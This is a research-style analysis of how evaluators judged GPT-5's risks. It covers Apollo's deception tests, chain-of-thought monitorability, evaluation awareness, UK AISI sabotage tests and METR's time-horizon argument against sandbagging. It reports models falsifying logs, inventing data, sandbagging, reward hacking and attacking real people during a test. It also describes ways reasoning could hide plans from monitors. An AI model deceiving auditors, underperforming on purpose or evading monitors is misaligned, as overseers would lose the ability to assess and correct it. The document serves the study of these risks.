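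There is also direct evidence that GPT-5 tends to write down its deceptions in its reasoning. When Apollo Research tested it in scenarios designed to tempt it to deceive people, it acted covertly about 4% of the time, and OpenAI reports that it showed deceptive reasoning before those actions. If Apollo relied partly on the reasoning to decide which actions were covert, this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

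OpenAI's own monitor, which looks for many kinds of deception, flagged about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's replies in a sample of conversations representing normal use, down from 4.8% for o3. In a check against labelled conversations, it caught 84% of the deceptive ones, and 81% of its flags were correct. Many of the deceptions were minor, but they show that the model's reasoning contained admissions a monitor could find. This fits OpenAI's assurance to METR that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The 84% detection rate has the same weakness as METR's 78%, because OpenAI could measure it only on deception already identified.

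In April 2026, eight months after the release, OpenAI added two more kinds of measurement to the card. One is monitorability, which is how well a monitor can work out safety-relevant facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. OpenAI used 13 evaluations in 24 environments, with gpt-5-thinking itself as the monitor. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

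Monitors that could read GPT-5's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. They also tended to do better when the reasoning was longer. On average, GPT-5's reasoning was easier to monitor than o3's. These results support METR's decision to read the traces. But OpenAI's monitor was a stronger model than the o4-mini that METR used, so METR probably learned less from the traces than OpenAI's results suggest.

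The other measurement is controllability, or how well a model can follow a user's instructions about its own reasoning, such as to leave out a certain word. OpenAI found that GPT-5 had low controllability, similar to o3's, and that longer reasoning is generally harder to control. A model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning on request would probably struggle to keep a sandbagging plan out of it over a long task. But OpenAI measured only control on request, and low controllability wouldn't reveal a plan that a model could make without writing it down.

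The clean review of GPT-5's reasoning traces is decent evidence against an elaborate scheme to fake its results. The model was bad at shaping its reasoning, often reasoned openly when it deceived people, and would have needed to hide the same plan in many runs. The review is much weaker evidence against simple underperformance or holding back on a few selected tasks.

Evaluators can't count on the same protection with later models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied controllability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Better pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text more accurately, improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI treats both measures as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects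 models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are already weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

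## Whether GPT-5 behaved differently when it suspected a test

METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes changed its approach to suit the evaluation, but OpenAI's system card gives no measurement of the effect. The best figures come from *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a follow-up to deception tests that Apollo Research ran before the release. There, Apollo withdrew its earlier conclusion, published in the card, that GPT-5 seemed to behave better when it suspected a test.

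### Apollo's deception tests

Apollo puts a model in situations where honesty conflicts with a goal and counts how often it takes a covert action, such as falsifying a record or using a tool it promised not to use. For the system card, Apollo collected more than 4,600 runs in over 180 environments. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking acted covertly in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3 and 28% for a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which OpenAI trains to comply with requests that the normal model would refuse.

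For the follow-up, Apollo averaged the rates from 24 environments and tightened its definition of a covert action in one of them. The averages were 2.46% for GPT-5 and 5.12% for o3, so GPT-5 still deceived about half as often.

In one environment, called Log Falsification, the model takes a measurement and reports it to an auditor, and an honest report could lead regulators to shut down the organisation. When the instructions gave GPT-5 a goal in mild terms, it reported a false value in 3% of runs. When they added that nothing else mattered, it did so in 21% of runs and stuck to the false value during the audit in 18% of runs. In one run with the mild goal, GPT-5 reported the temperature of a "backup refrigerator" that it had made up. o3 almost never lied in this environment, although it was more deceptive than GPT-5 overall.

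Apollo changed the wording of the goal and kept the rest of the scenario the same, so it could conclude that the wording caused the extra deception. Apollo could not control whether GPT-5 suspected a test, so it could only sort finished runs by what the model had written in its reasoning and compare the groups.

Apollo also saw GPT-5 sandbag on tests to avoid losing a capability that would help it reach a long-term goal, so the model will sometimes sandbag when it has a reason to. But Apollo designs its scenarios to tempt models into deception, while METR's ordinary coding and research tasks offer no obvious motive, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 sandbagged for METR.

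### What Apollo counted as awareness

Apollo distinguished two kinds of awareness. Grader awareness is reasoning about the purpose of the environment and which behaviour it rewards. Alignment-evaluation awareness is the narrower case of reasoning that the environment is a test of alignment, honesty or ethics. For example, a model that writes "the checker probably only looks at the final number" shows grader awareness, and one that writes "they want to see whether I'll lie to the auditor" shows both.

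Apollo had o3 read the reasoning and label each sample. A single remark about being tested was enough for a sample to count as aware, even if the model treated the situation as real for the rest of the run.

| Kind of awareness | All samples | Samples with a covert action |
|---|---|---|
| Grader awareness | 48.0% | 72.4% |
| Alignment-evaluation awareness | 14.4% | 7.2% |

In the system card, which used an earlier version of these labels, OpenAI reported that awareness of being tested was less common in transcripts with covert actions. It called this "some correlational evidence" that GPT-5's behaviour depends partly on whether it thinks it is being tested. The second row of the table is still consistent with this, since GPT-5 mentioned an alignment test half as often when it was deceiving someone.

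The first row shows the opposite pattern, with GPT-5 thinking about graders more often when it acted covertly. A model that thinks about how it will be scored does not necessarily behave better. Apollo attributes some of the change since the card to its new instructions for o3, which define grader awareness more broadly.

Across all 3,110 samples, Apollo also found a correlation of −0.051 between alignment-evaluation awareness and covert action, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. With so many samples, chance alone would rarely produce even this small a correlation (*p* = 0.004), but it is very weak. Awareness accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in whether GPT-5 acted covertly.

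The percentages and the correlation together imply that about 180 of the samples contained a covert action, and that GPT-5 mentioned an alignment test in about 13 of those. If the two had nothing to do with each other, the number would have been about 26. Put the other way round, GPT-5 acted covertly in roughly 3% of the samples where it mentioned an alignment test and 6% of the samples where it didn't. (Both are consistent with the lower average of 2.46%, which gives every environment equal weight however many samples it has.)

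### How pooling can create a correlation

GPT-5 showed twice as much deception in samples where it didn't mention a test as in samples where it did. This difference may come from the environments rather than from suspicion making GPT-5 more honest. Some environments look much more like tests of honesty than others, and some produce much more deception than others, so the two groups of samples may contain different mixes of environments.

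Suppose Apollo had only two environments, with 200 runs each. In one, a pharmacist asks the model to hide a dispensing error from an inspector. This is a fairly obvious test of honesty, so the model mentions a test in half the runs, and it rarely lies because the stakes are so clear. In the other, the model has to fix a program before a deadline, but one of the checks is impossible to pass. The model rarely thinks of this as a test of honesty, and it often fakes the result.

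| Environment | Does the model mention an alignment test? | Runs | Covert runs | Covert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Yes | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Pharmacy | No | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Programming | Yes | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Programming | No | 190 | 38 | 20% |
| Both together | Yes | 110 | 4 | 3.6% |
| Both together | No | 290 | 40 | 13.8% |

In both the pharmacy and the programming job, the model deceives as often when it mentions a test as when it doesn't. In the pooled data, it appears to deceive about a quarter as often when it mentions a test (correlation −0.145), because nearly all the runs with a mention come from the pharmacy, where it rarely deceives.

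Apollo's Impossible Coding Task was much like the programming job. GPT-5 seldom mentioned an alignment test there, and it acted covertly in 57% of runs under Apollo's original definition of deception but in 2.1% under the stricter one. Apollo notes that the stricter definition weakened the negative correlation, so the result in the card depended partly on how Apollo had defined deception in this one environment.

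Apollo then looked at each environment separately and found no significant relation between awareness and covert action in most of them. The exception was Covert Rule Violation. There, GPT-5 was more likely to act covertly in runs where it mentioned an alignment test (*r* = 0.271, *p* < 0.001). Testing some twenty environments should produce about one result below *p* = 0.05 by chance, but a result below 0.001 is probably real.

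The length of GPT-5's reasoning could explain the positive correlation in that environment, so the correlation doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave worse. Apollo observed that the model reasoned much more deeply about the ethical conflict when it went on to break the rule. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to mention a test, and the label requires only one mention.

One of Apollo's figures is hard to reconcile with its explanation. If differences between environments produced the negative correlation, environments with more awareness should tend to have less deception. Apollo checked this by treating each of 22 environments as one data point, and found almost no correlation (*r* = 0.014, *p* = 0.488). The explanation and this result could both be correct if a few environments with many samples account for the pooled figure, because the check weights all environments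 equally. Apollo doesn't discuss the discrepancy. The discrepancy doesn't support the original conclusion, though, since a real effect of awareness should also appear within environments.

### Why GPT-5 might still behave better in tests

Apollo no longer regards the correlation as clear evidence that GPT-5 behaves well because it suspects a test. But because GPT-5 so often reasons about what the environment rewards, and sometimes realises that it is in an alignment test, Apollo still can't rule out that the model behaves better in Apollo's environments than it would elsewhere.

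Each environment also has too few samples to show whether awareness of a test changed GPT-5's behavior. If the 3,110 samples come from the 22 environments, the average environment has about 140. GPT-5 would mention an alignment test in about 20 of those and act covertly in about 8. On average, about one of the 8 covert samples would contain a mention if awareness had no effect, compared with about 0.6 if awareness halved the rate of deception. Halving the rate would be an important effect, but 140 samples are too few to distinguish it from no effect.

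Comparing runs within an environment could also miss an effect present in every run. Suppose GPT-5 recognises the pharmacy as a test every time but writes this down only half the time. It would be equally cautious in all the runs, so whether it mentioned the test would not predict its behaviour. This is plausible, since Heidari and colleagues found that internal signs of a test and written remarks about one were barely correlated in the open models they studied.

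However, OpenAI notes in the system card that GPT-5 often went ahead with a covert action after considering that it might be in a test, so suspicion didn't always make it behave well. These cases are better evidence about GPT-5 than its good behaviour is, because the model could have behaved well to impress the evaluator.

A security incident in July 2026 suggests that deception matters even if the model thinks the victims are imaginary. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would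 harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. By that standard, GPT-5's covert actions are important evidence against it whether or not it suspected a test.

### The UK test for research sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GPT-5, in the case study where four models worked as research assistants inside an AI company. Souly and colleagues looked only for sabotage of safety research, whereas Apollo looked for many kinds of deception.

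They built each scenario from four choices:

- the aim of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or better at mathematics
- the work involved, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research would change the model doing the work or a different one
- whether the model worked alone or with a user

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then ran the scenario, playing the user and inventing the tools' output in a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. If the model under test refused or wrote that the situation looked like a test, Sonnet could rewind the conversation and try a different approach.

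An automated judge flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. Researchers read a subset and concluded that every one was a false alarm, usually because the model had made a poor choice with a reasonable justification. They can't completely rule out that one was a disguised sabotage attempt, but they think the models just occasionally misunderstood the scenarios.

This result is a little stronger for GPT-5 than for two of the other models, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. Those two often refused the research outright, so they had fewer chances to sabotage it. GPT-5 seldom refused, and the reviewers found no sabotage in its work.

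The study provides much less evidence on whether GPT-5 suspected a test. Souly and colleagues searched each model's output for remarks about testing and found none from GPT-5. But they couldn't see its reasoning, and GPT-5 writes little other text while using tools. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases with its reasoning switched off and 36.3% with it on. Apollo, which had limited access to GPT-5's reasoning, found that the model thought about grading in nearly half the samples. GPT-5 most likely had such thoughts in the AISI scenarios too.

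The missing reasoning also weakens the sabotage result. In later sabotage tests on newer Claude models, AISI looked at runs where the model had already reasoned about sabotage and was continuing with it, and compared the model's reasoning with how it presented its work. The two disagreed in 65% of these cases for Claude Mythos Preview, against 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reviewer who sees only the presentation can miss such sabotage, especially if the damage to the work is subtle.

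Souly and colleagues asked only the three Claude models to tell tests from real work, although their summary describes the result as covering "all models". They either showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test, or loaded one transcript as if it were the model's own recent history and asked whether it came from a test.

They also make a useful distinction between suspicion that comes from the environment and suspicion that comes from the task. Better engineering can remove environmental clues, such as a tool that returns obviously fake data. But a request to reduce a model's instinct for self-preservation may arouse suspicion however realistic the tools are. If the model meets the same tasks in real use, it will be equally suspicious there, so the test will still predict its behaviour. However, few real users ask for such things today, so this argument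 offers little support for the results of the sabotage scenarios.

### Changing what the model believes

To find out whether suspicion of a test causes good behaviour, researchers have to vary that suspicion. Apollo proposes doing this in two ways, by comparing versions of the same environment that look more or less like alignment tests, and by editing the model's reasoning to insert or suppress the thought that it is in a test.

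Log Falsification would suit the first experiment. Apollo could keep the goal, the measurement and the auditor the same in two versions, one where the company has a placeholder name and an empty email archive, and another where it has a believable name and a year of routine emails. If GPT-5 falsified the log in 3% of the test-like runs and 9% of the realistic ones, this would be good evidence that the model is more honest when a scenario looks like a test. The realistic version might also put more pressure on the model, for instance because colleagues seem to depend on the result, so Apollo would need several versions to separate the effect of pressure from the effect of looking like a test.

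Editing the reasoning avoids that problem because the scenario stays the same. Apollo could add "this looks like a test of my honesty" near the start of the reasoning in a randomly chosen half of the runs and compare the results. But a model might react differently to a planted sentence than to a suspicion it formed itself.

OpenAI has since run an experiment along these lines with other tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets an obstacle, such as a warning or restriction, and has to decide what to do. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change how often it did the right thing, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

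So these models' behaviour depended on what they thought the test measured, which would help explain why Apollo found no consistent relation. Apollo labelled whether GPT-5 wrote about a grader or an alignment test, but not whether it correctly guessed which behaviour Apollo was looking for. The effects of correct and incorrect guesses could cancel out.

Hsu and Arnesen also compared the evaluations with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the evaluations. Researchers usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well only during tests. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose. GPT-5 made similar mistakes in METR's tests, where it sometimes named the wrong evaluation. If it responds to such mistakes as these models did, its suspicions may have made it look worse in some tests. But the experiment covered responses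 to warnings and obstacles, and a model could respond quite differently to a chance to deceive an auditor.

Researchers can also change the model's internal representation of being tested, without touching the text at all. Heidari and colleagues did this with open models. They took 16 pairs of short prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and recorded the model's internal activity on each as a long list of numbers. Subtracting one list from the other and averaging over the pairs gives a direction that separates the two situations:

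*v* = (1/16) Σ (*a*<sub>user</sub> − *a*<sub>evaluator</sub>)

Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activity while it writes pushes that activity towards the evaluator side or the user side. When Heidari and colleagues pushed towards the evaluator side, the models wrote more openly about being tested, and their average scores for this rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing towards the user side didn't consistently lower the scores, which were already close to zero.

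This shows that the internal direction affects what the models write about tests. A researcher could test whether it also affects their honesty by applying the same push in a setting like Apollo's and counting the covert actions. The push would have to be weak, because at some strengths one of the models, Qwen3-32B, returned nothing, and a model that can barely write would take few covert actions whether or not it had become more honest. An equally strong push in a random direction would show how much of any change came from this loss of ability.

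### Awareness in late 2026

Such experiments have become more important since GPT-5, because newer models suspect tests much more often. The UK's AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The most comparable figure for GPT-5 is Apollo's 14.4%. The two figures come from different tests and counting methods, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the difference is too large to be explained by method alone.

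The counting method matters a good deal, as another figure for Mythos 5.2 shows. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 43% of its own audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and counted a transcript only if awareness seemed to influence a real choice, whereas Apollo's analysis of GPT-5 also counted passing thoughts about a test.

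cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. At 96%, nobody could get that estimate by sorting finished runs, as Apollo did for GPT-5. Out of 1,000 runs, only 40 would contain no thought of an alignment test. If the model deceived as rarely as GPT-5 did in Apollo's environments, about one of those 40 would include a covert action, and one run is not enough for any comparison.

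## How METR weighed the awareness when judging autonomy and sabotage risk

METR had no estimate of how GPT-5's suspicions affected its scores, so it couldn't correct for them. It asked instead whether gpt-5-thinking was capable enough to fake its results without anyone noticing. OpenAI gives the argument in a few dense sentences of the system card. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. gpt-5-thinking can sometimes tell that it is in a test.
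2. METR took no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so a sufficiently capable model could deliberately spoil the results.
3. Faking them robustly and strategically without getting caught is probably well beyond current models. It would take an unlikely jump in the model's capabilities, its affordances or its ability to keep its plans out of its reasoning.
4. METR saw no sign of such a jump in the model's scores, in the 789 runs it monitored or in OpenAI's written answers.
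5. The scores are therefore roughly right, and a model with those scores is too weak for any of the three risks, with some margin.

Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do. For example, if OpenAI had given gpt-5-thinking a private notebook that carried over between runs, the model could have recorded which tasks it had failed and kept its pretence consistent. That would be much harder without the notebook.

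METR concedes the first two steps, so how often GPT-5 suspected a test hardly matters to the argument, which depends almost entirely on the third step. METR did not expect that step to hold forever. It thought models closer to dangerous levels would need much more rigorous testing, perhaps with further training to bring out hidden abilities.

### What suspicion of a test puts at risk

A model that hid its programming ability would lead METR to underestimate how much it could speed up AI research. But a tenfold speed-up would be hard to hide from the engineers who use the model. To provide one while concealing its ability from METR, gpt-5-thinking would have to do much better work for OpenAI's staff than for the testers. If it held back with the staff too, it wouldn't speed up their research, though someone who stole the model could still elicit the ability.

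Everyday use is much less likely to reveal a hidden ability for rogue replication, because people don't ask models to do that at work. METR's conclusion here relies on the model being generally unreliable at long tasks, so a falsely low score would undermine it more than the conclusion about research speed.

For deception and sabotage, awareness of being tested could distort the scores. It is also part of the skill METR was trying to judge, since a careful saboteur has to know when nobody is testing it. GPT-5's wrong guesses about who was evaluating it are only mildly reassuring, because a saboteur doesn't need to know who is testing it. METR's runs were all tests, so they couldn't show how well GPT-5 would recognise a real opportunity for sabotage.

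### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's main evidence that GPT-5 was weak was the model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The original set had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for a graphics chip so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster. METR bases each task's length on the times of the people who succeeded, or estimates the length if there was no successful human attempt. The model tries each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Fix Embedding, the task GPT-5 recognised,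 comes from a group of tasks that METR rates at eight hours each. To pass, a model must match the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the task.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The model's chance of success is *p*, and *t* is the time the task takes a person. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The value of *β* determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

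The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that when AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

### GPT-5's result

OpenAI reports a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes for gpt-5-thinking, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. The figure for o3 was 1 hour 30 minutes. METR added o3 to its published list in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, 112 days later. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, horizons should grow by a factor of about 1.44 in that time, so the 1.5-fold increase between the two estimates doesn't look unusual.

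The interval is wide partly because tasks that take people equally long can differ a lot in difficulty for a model. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for models, every model's horizon would come out too high. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend more than any single model's figure. For the same reason, GPT-5's lead over o3 is somewhat more certain than either model's horizon.

A benchmark can also be too easy to measure a model's full ability. If a model failed only on broken tasks, its score would mostly reflect the limits of the benchmark. According to the card, GPT-5 may have been getting close to this point. However, METR found at least seven tasks that the model never completed and where METR was confident that it had reached a real limit of its ability, so a better model could have scored higher. This check is much weaker against sandbagging, because a model that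 failed skilfully on purpose would also appear to have reached a real limit.

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives enough detail to work out how GPT-5 should do on longer tasks. METR puts GPT-5's horizon there at 137 minutes for 50% success and 26 minutes for 80%. The formula is easier to use when rearranged to give the odds of failure:

(1 − *p*)/*p* = (*t*/*h*)^*β*

At 80% success, the odds of failure are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. So (26/137)^*β* = 1/4, which gives *β* = ln 4 ÷ ln(137/26) ≈ 0.83. For an eight-hour task, *t* is 480 minutes, and the odds of failure are (480/137)^0.83 ≈ 2.8. The chance of success is then 1/(1 + 2.8), or about 26%.

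On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 26% figure for eight-hour tasks probably reflects a similar split, with a few tasks that GPT-5 can do and many that it can't, rather than a one-in-four chance at each.

The curve is also an approximation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. GPT-5's 80% time horizon falls inside the flat stretch, so its success rate may drop faster on long tasks than this calculation assumes. Its success rate on eight-hour tasks would then be below 26%.

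### The revised task suite

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revised tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes (with an interval from 117 to 480 minutes), and o3's by 29%, from 94 to 121 minutes.

GPT-5 had not improved between the two estimates. METR attributes changes between its old and new estimates mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software. The new estimate for GPT-5 is still within the old confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes. It may be slightly high, because METR (2026) later corrected a fitting error that had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

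The same analysis helps address a concern about Fix Embedding. If GPT-5 recognised the task from its training data, it might also have remembered the solution, which would have inflated its measured time horizon. But about 85% of METR's tasks are private, and leaving out the public ones changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%. The main exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%.

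A model that thinks about the grader can also raise its score through reward hacking. METR counts unambiguous cheating as failure, and this can matter more than memory. In the Codex-Max evaluation, counting cheating as failure reduced the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

### Is the argument circular?

METR argues that GPT-5 is not capable enough to sandbag convincingly. The obvious weakness in this argument is that its evidence comes largely from tests that a very good sandbagger would fail on purpose, and so appear too weak to sandbag.

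METR addressed this worry in its Codex-Max report, arguing that it also based its view of the model's abilities on experience with earlier models, other benchmarks and what the developer expected from the scale of training. Sandbagging by a new model would not affect all of that evidence. The same kinds of evidence existed for GPT-5, though some are more independent than others.

Developers can roughly predict a model's ability from the computing power used to train it, and OpenAI told METR that GPT-5's results matched the prediction. The model can't change how much computing power OpenAI used. But the prediction relies on earlier models' test scores, which would be misleading if those models had sandbagged too.

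If models are sandbagging, though, they must have started at some point. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds and could not have deceived anyone. If later models had begun to hide more and more of their ability, measured progress should have slowed, but it sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically, and saw no very large jumps. Real progress could have been even faster, with the models hiding the difference, but they would have had to hide the right amount to keep the trend smooth. That would have been especially hard for GPT-5, because METR published the trend in March 2025, about six months after the model's stated knowledge cutoff.

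Other benchmarks aren't fully independent of METR's tests, because a model with a reason to underperform deliberately for METR might do the same for OpenAI. They still make deception harder, since the model would have to look equally weak on very different tests without seeing its other results. OpenAI found that GPT-5 improved modestly over earlier models on its tests of AI research ability. One test used 20 problems from OpenAI's own work, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5 scored highest of the models tested, but it correctly diagnosed only 2% of the problems on average.

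The hacking tests are more directly relevant to rogue replication. Pattern Labs found that gpt-5-thinking solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. In OpenAI's simulated networks, it completed none of the five attacks without hints.

Those network tests also produced the sort of result you would expect if a model were sandbagging. The smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did noticeably better than gpt-5-thinking and, with hints, was the first model to complete one of the harder attacks. OpenAI says the likely reason is that gpt-5-thinking typically works at shorter length on these tasks. That is plausible, and a better explanation than the larger model pretending to be less capable. But the result shows why agreement between benchmarks can't settle whether a model is sandbagging. Real results are uneven enough that an evaluator will often have to explain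 away an odd one.

METR supported its Codex-Max result by citing benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs. METR expects these to be quite similar to tasks the model trained on directly. A model that fails on purpose during reinforcement learning loses reward, so training should discourage it from holding back on this kind of work.

The best reply to the objection came only after the release. METR reported in November 2025 that agents, including GPT-5, generally do better on software benchmarks than in messier real work. If the model were sandbagging widely, users should find it more capable than its scores suggest. The difficulties of real work could mask a modest amount of sandbagging, but if GPT-5 had been hiding enough ability to make AI researchers ten times faster, its users would very probably have noticed.

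This evidence answers the circularity objection for general programming ability. It is much weaker for a narrow skill that people rarely use, because neither the scaling trend nor everyday coding would reveal such a skill.

METR has acknowledged a different circularity in its fourth conclusion, which allowed for further improvement no greater than the step from o3 to GPT-5. Another step of that size would bring the time horizon to about 3 hours 20 minutes. But the only way to know whether a new model is within that limit is to test it, and a model that sandbagged would seem to have improved less than it had. METR now prefers to define the limit by inputs such as months of development or computing power, which a model can't fake.

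### How large a deception would matter

GPT-5 could easily have hidden a little of its ability. When METR changed the tasks, GPT-5's measured time horizon changed by 55%, so nobody could detect a model that had deliberately lowered its score by 20%. But a difference that small wouldn't change the conclusions, because a dangerous model would have to hide much more of its ability to look safe.

METR's November 2025 forecast is a later point of comparison. METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months if existing trends held. It resampled its data many times to get a range of growth rates and a range of starting points for Codex-Max. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had similar models internally 60 days before the release. Its worst case for each future date was the time horizon that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which for April 2026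 was 13 hours 25 minutes.

Other reasonable projections would give different answers, so METR settled on 20 hours as an upper bound. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too low for a tenfold research speed-up or rogue replication. METR expects agents to do worse in real work than on its tests, which are less messy. Kwa and colleagues checked the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or a changing environment, and found no more than 8 in any task. Writing a good research paper would involve between 9 and 15. In a separate note, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model has to operate a computer by sight. A rogue system would probably need to do some tasks of this kind.

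Twenty hours, a level METR still considered low-risk, is almost nine times GPT-5's measured horizon of 137 minutes, or about three doublings. For its true horizon to be that long, GPT-5 would have had to hide at least one to two years of progress, depending on which trend one uses.

The formula shows roughly how much deliberate failure that would take. The table is for a hypothetical model that has a true horizon of 20 hours and the same *β* as GPT-5, and that deliberately fails tasks to reproduce GPT-5's results.

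| Time the task takes a person | True success rate | Success rate to imitate | Share of its successes it must turn into failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes | 96% | 80% | 17% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 67% | 28% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 86% | 50% | 42% |
| 8 hours | 68% | 26% | 62% |

To hide deliberate underperformance, the model would need to fail more often as tasks got longer. If it gave up on everything above two hours, its success rate would drop sharply there and its 50% and 80% horizons would be close together. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.3 times its 80% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found a ratio between 4 and 6 in other models. The model would also have to fail the same tasks other models fail, since models tend to succeed and fail at the same ones (the average correlation is about 0.73).

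METR also tried GPT-5 on two software projects that it thinks would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game. GPT-5 failed every attempt at both, as Codex-Max did later. A model with a 20-hour time horizon should succeed at tasks of around that length about half the time, so if GPT-5 had been that capable, it would also have had to fail these projects on purpose.

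All this makes the third step of METR's argument convincing for a broad deception in August 2025. The same argument has since become harder to make, because ordinary progress has closed most of the gap. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That model was the highest on METR's list in March 2026, so no OpenAI model that METR had measured by then had exceeded the worst case in its forecast. But Opus 4.6 also completed Fix Embedding in every attempt, a task that METR had said models within its forecast might still fail more than 20% of the time.

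By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is below its own 20-hour yardstick. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) confirms that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it still thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but said it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 was low. It also says the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

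### Why METR dropped lab sabotage

The argument that GPT-5 isn't capable enough to be dangerous is weakest for sabotage. Deleting an inconvenient case from a safety test might take a programmer five minutes, and GPT-5 is reliable at five-minute tasks. Choosing a change that does real damage and that nobody will trace is harder, and a time horizon doesn't measure that ability. The difficulty also depends on the company, since a model could do far more harm where it alone checks other models' code than where an engineer reads every line.

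Three months after the GPT-5 evaluation, METR left general lab sabotage out of its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it was hard to define and might require much deeper engagement with the developer. The one part METR kept was whether the model could tamper with the evidence for the assessment. METR also asked OpenAI for assurances about the model's role in the company's safety and security work.

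This left a gap. METR acknowledged that models could contribute to a takeover by sabotaging AI developers, even if they couldn't automate research or survive on their own. Its finding that Codex-Max posed low risk therefore covers less than its finding about GPT-5, although Codex-Max was more capable.

METR engaged more deeply with Anthropic, which argued in an October 2025 report that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts, so METR could examine a detailed argument by people who knew how the company used its models. OpenAI's card mentions no such document for GPT-5.

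## What METR took on trust and what it could not examine

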